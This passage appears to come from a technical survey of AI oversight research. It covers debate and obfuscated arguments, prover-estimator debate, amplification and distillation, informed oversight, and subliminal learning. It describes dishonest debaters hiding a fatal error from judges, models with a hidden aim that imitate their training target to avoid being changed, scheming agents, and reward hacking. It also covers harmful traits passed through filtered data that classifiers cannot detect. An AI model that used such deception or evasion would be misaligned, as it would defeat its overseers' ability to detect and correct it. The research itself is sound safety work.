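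OpenAI's findings are about a single model's reasoning, so they do not show how well separate contexts would work with Astra. They do apply to the calls that divide the question and combine the answers, because each of these is a single model given the whole task. A call that answers one subquestion could also write misleading reasoning, but it would have less information about which final answer its reply might favour. A separate context hides very little, though, if the subquestion repeats the user's suggestion or reveals enough to guess the main question.

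## Obfuscated arguments: when almost every step is sound

A final answer can rest entirely on its written subanswers and still be wrong because one of them is false. Nobody can check every subanswer in a large task tree. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two competing AI systems choose which ones a person will examine. One defends an answer by dividing it into subclaims. The other picks a subclaim that it considers false, and the first defends it in the same way. Once they reach a claim simple enough for a human to judge, a human decides which system is right.

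In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program. Its opponent objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes a step that calls a software library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the program uses a different version of the library. The judge can settle the dispute by looking up the version, without understanding the rest of the code.

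In effect, the debaters search the tree on the judge's behalf. If every claim has ten subclaims, a tree six levels deep has a million leaves, but six choices are enough to reach any one of them. The early theoretical results assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always work out which subclaim was false. Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without knowing which subclaim is false.

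### Debates about physics

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) reported tests of debate with people in all the roles. The questions were physics problems, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The first judges, recruited online, were often inattentive. Later judges had to answer all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly, but also get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate problems would still be hard for them.

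At first, dishonest debaters had several ways to mislead a judge, and the researchers added a rule against each:

| Dishonest tactic | New rule |
|---|---|
| Avoiding precise answers | Each debater states explicit claims, and the next round is about one of them |
| Making true claims that are misleading together | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Using an ambiguous word and choosing its meaning later | The opponent can question a copy of the debater from when it made the statement |
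| Raising the same question again and again | A debater pays part of its score to choose the next branch |

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement could answer instead.

Even under all these rules, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody could locate. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying. At the early branches of such an argument, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easy way to find it without examining every statement.

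Honest arguments looked much the same. Some had about 30 statements with less than half of the tree written out. In these, even where the debaters disagreed most about a statement at a leaf, one was roughly 100 per cent confident that it was true and the other roughly 96 per cent. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident, which the researchers thought was probably too much to ask.

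Barnes and Christiano published examples of these arguments but no success rate. Someone replied in the discussion under their post that nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. The experiments therefore show that people can build such arguments, at least in physics, but not how often the tactic would work against a determined expert.

### A number with unknown factors

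Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. A standard test can quickly show that such a number is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors. Suppose that two debaters disagree about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs the test and defends it with two claims:

- A certain lemma is true.
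- If the lemma is true, the test is always right when it finds that a number is not prime.

The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims of its own:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X, apart from itself.

The honest debater knows that at least one of the second pair is false, but cannot say which. The smaller of the two primes is less than $2^{1024}$, so a debater who could always tell whether it lay below a given number could find it in about 1,024 steps by repeatedly halving the range. Widely used cryptography relies on nobody being able to factor the product of two such primes efficiently. The dishonest debater can likewise insist that a step in the honest argument must be wrong without saying which.

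As the debate continues, the dishonest debater divides the numbers into narrower and narrower ranges. Almost every range contains no factor, so a judge who checks one will almost certainly find nothing wrong. The judge will also find nothing wrong with any step of the honest argument.

Barnes and Christiano do not expect this example to defeat debate. The honest debater may be able to explain that an error in a proof of the test would be far easier to find than a factor, so failing to find an error is stronger evidence that none exists. The proof may also be short enough to check in full. The physics arguments had no such obvious difference.

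### Subclaims that are true half the time

A dishonest debater can build obfuscated arguments on other subjects by choosing a subclaim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, and would be true about half the time if the answer were wrong. The subclaim should also sound like something an honest debater would say, and be substantial enough to support the answer. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that the answer follows from it, then defends each of these statements in the same way.

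The method is easiest to see in formal logic. Suppose the debater has to defend a claim $P$. The debater picks an unrelated statement $B$ that is about 50 per cent likely to be true, and replaces $P$ with two claims:

$$B \Rightarrow P \qquad\text{and}\qquad (B \Rightarrow P) \Rightarrow P.$$

The first means "if B, then P". The second means "if that implication holds, then P". If both are true, $P$ must be true as well. In logic, "if B, then P" is false only when $B$ is true and $P$ is false, which gives the following results:

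| P | B | First claim | Second claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True or false | True | True |
| False | True | **False** | True |
| False | False | True | **False** |

Splitting a true claim produces two true claims, and splitting a false claim produces one true and one false. If the debater starts with a false claim and splits every claim in each of ten rounds, using a new $B$ for each split, the argument ends in 1,024 claims, exactly one of them false. Which claim is false depends on which of the $B$s are true. If nobody knows that, any of the 1,024 could be the false one.

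The honest debater may have excellent reasons for rejecting $P$, such as the result of a primality test or long experience with similar physics problems, but those reasons have nothing to do with the $B$s. The honest debater can only give each of the 1,024 claims a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false, while the dishonest debater insists that each is certainly true. If a judge examines one claim at random, the dishonest debater will seem slightly more accurate 1,023 times out of 1,024. Barnes and Christiano had already replaced winning and losing with a score for accurate probabilities, which rewards honesty on average. But with an argument like this one, the dishonest debater would receive the large penalty for overconfidence only about once in a thousand debates.

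Even an honest debater's argument may not reflect how the debater reached the conclusion. For example, an expert who sees at once how a ball will move may have to give a layperson a long explanation that bears little resemblance to that insight. A judge who is suspicious of arguments with this mismatch might therefore suspect honest ones too.

### What random checks can find

If the debaters cannot direct the judge to the error, the judge can only check steps at random. Suppose an argument has $N$ steps, of which $m$ are false, and the judge checks $n$ of them. The chance of finding at least one false step is about

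$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{N}\right)^n.$$

If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2 per cent chance of finding it. If 50 steps are false, the chance of finding at least one is about 64 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, the judge would need to check 950 steps in the first case and fewer than 60 in the second.

Checking a few steps and finding no errors is therefore weak evidence that a long argument is sound. Suppose a judge initially thinks a 1,000-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step. After checking 20 steps and finding no errors, the judge should be only 50.5 per cent confident that it is sound. If an unsound argument would have to contain 50 false steps, the same result should raise the judge's confidence to about 74 per cent. These figures assume that judges recognise a false step when they see it,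 which Ought's judges often failed to do.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument on this basis only if it is small or robust. A small argument has few enough steps for a search to find a single error. In a robust argument, the conclusion holds unless many of the steps are false, so if the conclusion is wrong, a random check has a good chance of finding a false step. A team that has the resources to check every step hardly needs a debate, because it can have an AI write out the whole argument and then run a checker trained to imitate a human judge.

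This gave up much of the original hope that debaters could establish the truth of an enormous argument by exploring a few small parts of it. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough. An expert can often be justifiably 90 per cent confident in an answer without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could verify at every step.

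### The same difficulty in amplification

Iterated amplification has no dishonest debater, but it can have the same problem if a decomposition includes questions that the model cannot answer. Suppose a person asks the model whether RSA-2048 has a factor in each of 1,000 ranges. The model cannot work this out, but "no" is nearly always right, so it answers "no" every time. The person combines the answers correctly and concludes that the number is prime. A good decomposition of another question might produce a very similar list of answers and reach the right conclusion. The discussion under *Debate update* includes a short version of the argument that people cannot always tell two such decompositions apart without unpacking them completely.

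This problem is separate from whether HCH could answer the question, since with enough people HCH could try every possible factor. A trained model that stands in for the lower levels of the tree cannot do that much work, and distillation gives it no correct answers to learn from when its training answers are also guesses.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) discusses two ways to limit the problem in debate. In the first, the debater writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, and the opponent points to a false one. The judge checks only that step, however long the argument is. Since no subclaim is left unexplained, the opponent can find the error without solving a harder problem. But the argument might be far too long to write out, even if the AI reached its answer quickly.

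The second idea is for the opponent to test whether the first debater can solve the kind of subproblem it has created. In the factoring example, the opponent could multiply two primes of its own and ask which range contains a factor of the result. A debater that failed this test would have little credibility when it claimed that a certain range contained no factor of RSA-2048. According to the post, the approach works for some problems and fails for others.

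### Probabilities in place of accusations

Prover-estimator debate no longer requires the opponent to find the error. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced it in June 2025. The first debater, Alice, is the *prover*, and the second, Bob, is the *estimator*. A debate proceeds as follows:

1. Alice gives an answer, and Bob estimates how likely it is to be right.
2. Alice divides the current claim into subclaims.
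3. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim for which she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong. That becomes the current claim, and they return to the second step.
5. At the bottom of the tree, a human judges the remaining claim.

Alice and Bob play a zero-sum game in which Alice earns a reward for correctly predicting whether Bob's estimates are too high or too low. At each level, the protocol compares his estimate for a claim with what his estimates for its subclaims imply. At the bottom, it compares his estimate with the human's judgement. Alice also gets a reward at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate.

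Suppose that Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can estimate that each is 90 per cent likely to be true, but that they cannot all be true. His estimates are consistent with his view that the main claim is false. To keep the calculation simple, suppose that a human then judges whichever subclaim Alice picks. If she bets that 90 per cent is too low, she gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average, she gains

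$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

Alice does no better by betting the other way. Bob therefore only has to express his uncertainty well enough that Alice cannot profit from it, which he can do without finding the false subclaim.

But a dishonest Bob could give the same estimates when all ten subclaims are true. An honest Alice would then gain 0.1 by pointing out that an estimate was too low. In an argument with 1,000 essential subclaims, Bob would need to be off by only 0.001 on each, and her gain would be almost too small to distinguish from zero.

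To rule this out, the method requires Alice's argument to be *stable*. If each subanswer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$, where $\rho$ is a fixed number. A low $\rho$ means a robust argument. For example, suppose two-thirds of studies find a drug effective, and the claim is that most do. To overturn the claim, one-sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong, so $\rho$ is 4. If Bob denies the conclusion, he has to say that the favourable studies have, on average, at least a one in four chance of being wrong, and an honest Alice can profit from such a large error. If the conclusion needs all $q$ subclaims to be true, $\rho$ is $q$.

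Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results for a debate with $d$ levels:

- If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and has a stable argument, she can secure an expected reward of at least $1/\rho^{\,d+1}$, whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy that Alice adopts, Bob has a reply that keeps her average reward from wrong answers close to zero, even if her arguments are unstable and obfuscated.

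Bob finds suitable estimates by repeatedly playing Alice against herself and adjusting the estimates until she cannot distinguish them from the truth. The paper describes his effort as comparable to Alice's, but one factor in the upper bound on his effort grows as $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each step. That factor is 64 with two subclaims and about a billion with ten, so the result applies only when each step produces a small, fixed number of subclaims.

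The theorem in the first version of the paper contained an error in its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected it, and joined the original three as authors. The results above come from the corrected version of July 2026.

### How much of the original problem remains

The protocol discounts every unstable argument, including correct ones. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post about the original paper, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety. If the only available argument for a true claim is unstable, the protocol may reject the claim, but it does not reward Alice for lying.

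In the discussion under the post, Beth Barnes, who had led the physics experiments with Christiano, praised the technical work but did not think it should substantially change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. She said the protocol did not solve the examples in her original post. She had always known that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the problem was how to accept the honest arguments that looked like the dishonest ones.

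Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, asked why this was not a significant advance. He thought most people who knew about the problem had not realised that it need only make a protocol lose some correct answers. He also wondered whether Barnes's objection was that Bob's strategy would take too many resources in practice. Irving agreed with Barnes that the work did not settle how serious the problem was, and hoped to organise more experiments with people.

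Barnes saw two remaining reasons for hope. Obfuscated arguments might rarely matter in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because most things debaters know have a compact and stable argument. Alternatively, somebody might design a protocol that detects whether the debaters could find an error if there were one. She thought that unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate without examples of translated text, was probably a case where a model knows something but has no compact and stable argument for it.

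The other exchanges were about the protocol's assumptions. A commenter called Gurkenglas asked what would happen if Alice knew where the error was and Bob did not. Irving replied that the theory assumes they have the same abilities and knowledge, as they might if they were copies of one model. If Alice were much stronger, she could make arguments that Bob had no defence against. Charlie Steiner asked about systematic bias in the human judges. Irving accepted that this could make the answer wrong even if somebody explored every branch of the tree, in which case a better method of choosing branches would not be enough.

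### Why fragile arguments are expensive to check

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice again divides her claim into subclaims, but now she says which are true. If Bob shows that the conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

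Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 published papers support a modelling assumption, and that a majority would be enough to justify it. If a majority does not support it, Alice must have miscounted at least 17 of the 66. Bob can find one of these about a quarter of the time by picking a paper at random, even if he knows nothing about the papers. If Alice instead claims that exactly 50 of the 99 support it, a single miscounted paper would overturn the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol lets him reject such an argument as too fragile.

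When the argument has several levels, Bob has to pick a false subclaim at each one. With a $\rho$ of 4 and three levels, he catches a false answer in an average of at least one in $4^3 = 64$ debates, so about 300 debates would give him a 99 per cent chance of catching it. That is far fewer than the $99^3 = 970{,}299$ leaves of the full tree, which has 99 subclaims at each node. But if the argument needs every subclaim to be true, $\rho$ is 99, and random debates take at least as much work as examining the whole tree.

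This protocol gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. An honest debater doesn't need to adapt to the opponent's strategy, and the guarantee holds for each question rather than on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box, only asking questions and receiving answers. Any such method needs a number of judgements proportional to $\rho^d$, as long as the leaves are all different questions. This formalises Barnes and Christiano's conclusion. Doing better would require using something about how people judge, or perhaps exploiting limits on what Alice can compute.

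### When subanswers share the same mistake

A conclusion that rests on many pieces of evidence is robust only if those pieces are unlikely to all fail together. Brown-Cohen and Irving say that stable arguments exist whenever a claim has enough independent evidence. They leave open how often such evidence exists and whether a human judge could tell that it was independent.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which Irving and Pfau wrote with two colleagues in 2026, argues that existing protocols do not handle this problem satisfactorily. Earlier protocols mostly assume that a person can judge each subtask correctly and that the answers are easy to combine, as in a logical deduction. But in an overall assessment of whether a new AI agent is safe, many subanswers would be uncertain judgements expressed as probabilities. The paper describes ten hypothetical research papers that each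 give some evidence that an agent is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave, a mistake in that theory could undermine them all.

Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose the agent is initially 50 per cent likely to be scheming, and each paper's result would be twice as likely if it were not. Ten independent results would reduce the estimated risk to about 0.1 per cent, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence and the risk remains 50 per cent. The overall risk is then about

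$$0.1 \times 50\% + 0.9 \times 0.1\% \approx 5\%,$$

or about fifty times the first estimate. A reviewer could find that each paper had correctly analysed its own experiment. The mistake would be in treating the ten as independent when combining them.

The stability condition allows for shared errors, but this limits what it can guarantee. With a $\rho$ of 4, if each study has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion could have up to a 40 per cent chance of being wrong, a much weaker assurance than 0.1 per cent. To get a stronger guarantee, somebody has to work out how the errors are related. Several papers may share a weakness even when no two seem connected, and AI researchers trained on the same data may make the same mistakes. The voting methods that made a million correct moves possible also depended on errors being mostly independent.

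A supervisor could ask an agent to select a few key papers, which would be easier to combine, but the supervisor would then have to trust the agent's selection. The 2026 paper suggests instead that agents periodically produce a few new studies that capture the findings of a large body of research. To test how much information the new studies preserve, a separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from them alone.

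### Early tests with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the two roles in prover-estimator debate. The questions were about long passages, and a stronger model replaced the human judge. They began with a one-billion-parameter Llama model and later tried versions with three and eight billion. They trained the estimator to match the judge's verdicts and used reinforcement learning to train the prover.

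Neither role improved reliably. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and its prover's behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50 per cent throughout. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn from them, and argue that it is not simply due to scale. Their experiments cannot establish this, because all the models were small and the debates were short. They do not think the result refutes the protocol. They did not measure obfuscation, since the models failed to learn even when no one was trying to hide an error.

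Other tests of debate in general have had better results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares two ways of training models on mathematics problems with an AI judge. When a single model trained to please the judge, its scores kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training with debate could reduce this problem. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer. On code, logic and mathematics, debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

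Better average accuracy does not show whether a judge can resist an argument designed to hide its error. In the 2025 discussion, Irving said that most experiments since the original physics debates had been too limited to detect the problem. Barnes wanted future tests to measure whether well-trained judges reach the right answer very reliably, rather than whether they slightly beat a baseline. Pfau suggested questions about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that was correct at every step, and the honest debater would have to convince the judge that the textbook had not used it.

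## What a distilled model keeps and loses

Debates, votes and searches for a faulty step all need a tree to work on, and distillation removes the tree. A user who asks the distilled model a question gets an answer and nothing else. The main reason to distil is cost. A tree that extends five levels below the root, with three subquestions under each question, needs

$$1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364$$

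model calls. The distilled model needs one.

The reduction in calls grows when the distilled model becomes the assistant in the next round. A composite that divides a question among three copies of the distilled model needs four calls. If the copies imitate the five-level tree perfectly, the composite gives the same answers as a six-level tree, which would need 1,093 calls.

Christiano thought that a safe system had to be nearly as fast as its rivals. In a 2018 exchange with Yudkowsky, he wrote that "even a 10x slowdown is almost totally doomed". The calls in a tree are often shorter than a single call that answers the whole question, so 364 of them need not take 364 times as much computation. A full tree of that size could still easily be too slow by his standard. OpenAI's book summariser kept using its tree, but distilling the tree would have saved little computation.

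### An answer without a record

Suppose the town council uses a distilled model to estimate whether a night bus would cost less than £1 million a year, and the answer is yes. The council has no intermediate estimates to check. If the answer proves wrong, nobody can trace the error to a step, because the model recorded no steps. The council could ask for an explanation, but the model would produce it afterwards, and it might not describe how the model reached its answer. Running the tree on the same question might give the council good reasons to believe the answer, but it wouldn't show how the model reached it.

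The model can also match the tree on every training question and differ from it on new ones. Suppose that every affordable route in the training questions was shorter than 20 kilometres and every unaffordable one was longer. A model that used only length would reproduce all the tree's answers. It would also approve a short route with an expensive ferry crossing, which the tree would have rejected because it includes a subquestion about fares. Christiano and colleagues note that the choice of training questions also determines how a model allocates its limited capacity, so it may handle rare kinds of question badly even if the training set includes them.

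How much of a procedure a model can absorb depends partly on its training. In 2024, Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber trained language models to write out the steps of a calculation, then gradually removed the steps in further training until the models gave only the answer. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers this way with up to 99 per cent accuracy. With ordinary training on questions and answers, it could not get beyond four digits. The model still wrote the product one digit at a time, which gave it several passes to work out the answer. It kept the skill after the steps were removed, but a reader could no longer see the partial results, where an error might have shown up.

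### A model with another aim

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a more serious way in which a model can depart from what its developers trained it to do. Training selects a model for its behaviour on the training questions, regardless of what produces that behaviour. A model capable of pursuing aims could therefore have learned any aim that leads to the right answers on those questions. Making the model's aim match the training target is called *inner alignment*, and choosing a good target is called *outer alignment*. Most of the debate about HCH concerns outer alignment, and even a perfect tree would leave inner alignment unsolved.

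For example, one model might aim to answer as the tree would, and another to have reviewers accept its answers. The two models behave identically while reviewers compare each answer with the tree's. Once nobody runs the tree, the second model has reason to give whichever answer people find most convincing. A third model might have an unrelated aim and imitate the tree only to prevent further training from changing that aim. As long as all three give the same answers, no test of the answers alone can tell them apart.

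In iterated amplification, the next composite contains copies of the distilled model. If a person asks ten copies whether the model is safe, all ten may share the model's aim.

Hubinger has discussed versions of amplification that add a safeguard to imitation. In one, the composite inspects the model during training, using tools for examining neural networks. In another, it searches for situations in which the model would misbehave and trains the model on them. The search cannot construct every such situation. For example, a model might misbehave only when it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, which nobody can supply. Christiano proposed that the searcher could describe such an input instead of producing it, and that the overseer could then work out how the model would respond. This requires the overseer to understand the model well enough to predict its behaviour on an input that nobody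 has seen.

### Three copies and a vote

Small faults can also accumulate from round to round, as errors can from level to level. If the composite makes ten calls and any bad one spoils the result, a 1 per cent failure rate per call becomes almost 10 per cent for the composite. The model that imitates it starts the next round with that higher rate.

In 2016, Christiano proposed *reliability amplification* to bring the rate down between rounds. Three copies of the model discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each copy then approves the proposals it finds acceptable, and the system picks at random among those with the most approval. Suppose that each copy goes wrong independently with probability $\varepsilon$, that a single bad copy gets its way with probability $q$, and that two bad copies always do. The chance of a bad decision is then approximately

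$$3\varepsilon q + 3\varepsilon^2.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 1 per cent, the results are as follows:

| Chance that one bad copy gets its way | Bad decisions after the vote | Bad results from a composite of ten such decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 2.4% | 0.10% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.32% | 3.2% |
| 33% | 1.0% | 9.7% |

The vote lowers the failure rate as long as a bad copy wins less than about a third of the time. But to offset the damage from combining ten decisions, the bad copy must win less than 3% of the time.

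Christiano pointed out several reasons why voting among copies might not work. Voting does not help if there are 99 different good answers and one bad one, and the copies with good answers cannot recognise each other's as good. The copies also need similar abilities, since a much cleverer bad copy could win the discussion. In a task with many steps, the vote might commit all the copies to the start of a plan that only one of them understands, so they first have to agree on a plan that any of them could continue.

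The assumption of independence is especially doubtful for copies of one distilled model. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that shared weights may make AI systems' outputs more correlated than people's.

### Inputs that always cause failure

Voting cannot help with an input on which every copy fails. Christiano's *security amplification* is meant to make such inputs harder to find. He preferred to measure how hard they are to find rather than how common they are, because a rare input is still dangerous if it is easy to construct. The procedure would alternate with distillation, which may make bad inputs easier to find again. If security amplification made an attacker's search 100 times harder, each round would leave the system ten times more secure if distillation made the search ten times easier, but ten times less secure if distillation made it 1,000 times easier.

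Christiano's method relies on the small messages and pointers of low-bandwidth HCH to protect workers from corrupting texts. But the distilled model may read a whole text at once, as the network in the 2018 experiment saw the whole context. It could then fail on a text that no worker in the tree read in full. Training on the tree's answers to hostile texts might teach the model to resist similar texts, but an attacker can look for a different kind.

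The tree is not fully protected either. A critic observed that workers who pass pointers can carry out any computation. They could therefore run a harmful program contained in the input, even if none of them read enough of it to be corrupted.

### Knowing what the model knows

The composite can catch faults in the distilled model only if it has at least as much information about each answer as the model does. Christiano called the problem of meeting this requirement *informed oversight*. For example, a model rewarded for producing an original picture might copy one by an obscure artist. An overseer who knows far more about art in general than the model does, but has never seen that picture, may give the copy a high mark.

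Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the problem formally. An overseer B rewards a weaker agent A for an action $y$. B cares about the action's true value, $U(y)$, but can reward A only according to its own estimate, $B(y)$. If B's estimate makes good use of everything A knows, A does best by making $U(y)$ as high as it can. Otherwise, A may be able to raise $B(y)$ in some other way, even though B is smarter.

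One possible solution is to show A's thought processes to the overseer. The LessWrong entry *informed oversight* points out that the overseer would then have to understand something about how A's mind is built, and that a solution with weaker assumptions would be preferable. Christiano suggested training one part of the model, which shares weights with the rest, to explain what the rest is doing.

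Another approach is to reward explanations. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* describes an agent that receives the overseer's mark for its action plus a bonus for an informative explanation. The two rewards conflict when a good explanation would lower the mark. Suppose the copied picture gets eight points if nobody knows it is a copy and two if the agent admits it, and a full explanation adds up to three. The agent then gets eight points for saying nothing and at most five for being honest. A bonus of more than six points would give the honest agent a higher total, but the bonus could then count for more than the quality of the picture.

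Zhu's question about HCH and Ramanujan concerns a more demanding property, *universality*. Christiano hoped that a composite might know everything that the model it supervises knows, including each fact or technique behind an answer. Doing better on average would not be enough, since a model with a harmful aim could use a single fact that the composite lacked. The composite can study the model's training data for the same patterns, but its explicit reasoning is not guaranteed to find everything the model learned. A composite that is not universal also cannot be relied on to find a hidden aim during training.

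### Yudkowsky's objection to imperfect copies

Yudkowsky argued in 2018 that the appeal of imitation depended on its being exact. A developer can easily test that a trained program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to establish that the program does nothing else, such as secretly using a computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. An exact copy of a trustworthy person avoids this problem because it has only that person's properties.

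An inexact copy may lose this protection, depending on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky thought that a copy known to be exactly like Christiano but five IQ points lower would probably still be safe. But a copy that people merely could not tell apart from him might have any harmful property that people cannot detect. Exact imitation would also require enormous ability, just as playing Go exactly like a particular master is harder than beating him. A system that could imitate a person so well might be dangerous before anyone could use it to make AI safe. The problem grows in the next round, because the new model imperfectly imitates a group of imperfect imitations.

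Christiano agreed that his proposal could not rely on perfect imitation. He wanted the imitations to be free of harmful optimisation, even if they made many ordinary mistakes. Informed oversight would help identify harmful actions, and other techniques would be used to search for situations where the model might behave badly. He said if somebody convinced him either part was impossible, he would largely accept that the approach was doomed.

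His reply makes the requirement more realistic, because a model can be worse than the tree at transit planning without being dangerous. But it makes the safety argument depend less on imitation and mostly on whether the overseer can recognise a harmful aim. If the overseer can't, a close match between the model's answers and the tree's does little to show that the model is safe.

### A preference passed on through numbers

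A 2025 experiment by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that a model can acquire more from training data than a reader can see in it. They called this *subliminal learning*. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it produce unrelated material, such as lists of numbers. After removing anything that referred to the trait, they trained a student model on the rest, and the student often acquired the trait. They also found the effect when the material was code or written reasoning, and when the trait was a harmful tendency.

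van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with freely available models:

1. A system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation, tells the teacher that it loves a particular animal or person.
2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers 30,000 times.
3. A program removes badly formatted answers, and 10,000 of the rest become training data.
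4. A student that starts as the same model, without the prompt, trains on these answers.
5. A control student trains on numbers from a teacher that had no such prompt.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the student whose teacher had a preference for Donald Trump named him in about 78 per cent of its answers about politicians, compared with about 0.06 per cent for the control student. This was an extreme case, and students of teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control student did. Preferences transferred less strongly in Gemma 3 and hardly at all in Ministral 8B. Chess moves also transmitted preferences, but less strongly than numbers.

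Inspecting the numbers would not have revealed the problem. A classifier trained to separate a panda-loving teacher's sequences from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers expected shorter numbers to carry less hidden signal, but single digits transmitted preferences more strongly than three-digit numbers did.

### Why the starting model matters

The effect is most consistent when the teacher and student begin as the same model. A simplified calculation shows one reason. Let the student have weights $\theta$ and the teacher weights $\theta + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, their outputs differ by approximately $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student takes a small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference,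 its weights change by

$$\Delta = \eta J^\top J\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta^\top\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The step therefore never goes against the direction that gave the teacher its trait, whether the input concerns owls or numbers. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind. The calculation no longer applies if the student starts with unrelated weights, because its outputs then differ from the teacher's for many other reasons. It also covers only teachers whose weights were altered, which excludes a prompted teacher because its weights are the same as the student's.

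Hadley and Gultepe (2026) suggest in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that a model's many accidental links, such as those between cats and certain numbers, explain both cases. In a student with the same links, the numbers can lead back to cats. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. If meaningful associations carried the signal, such as a cat's nine lives leading to more nines, the noise should have weakened it. Instead, the change in preferences became 1.9 times larger in Gemma and 1.3 times larger in Llama.

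Meaning probably still plays some part. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how training on one teacher's data affected a student's preference for 30 related options. Preferences spread more strongly within groups of similar options in all 30 experimental settings. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 678 of 900 cases, another option gained more than the one the teacher preferred, so a developer who tested only for the teacher's exact preference could miss the change.

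### How fragile is the effect?

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The size of the addition depends on a setting called the rank. A preference for wolves rose from a baseline of 8.9 per cent to 50.4 per cent at rank 32, but only to 10.3 per cent at rank 512. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

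It also depended on the system prompt. The next table shows how often students named wolves at rank 8. The prompts identified the model as either Qwen or ChatGPT, or were empty:

| Prompt during training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with an empty prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| Empty | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

A reviewer who tested the last student under the name Qwen would have found almost no interest in wolves. The effect is fragile, so a test under the wrong conditions can miss it.

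The claim that LoRA is responsible may be too strong. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe searched for suitable training settings for each model and got almost every answer to name the target animal. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, strengthened the effect by training only the embedding matrix, which converts words and parts of words into numbers. This and a second change, adding meaningless tokens to the student's prompt, also produced the effect in models that had not shown it before. Failure to transmit a trait in one experiment is therefore weak evidence that the data are harmless.

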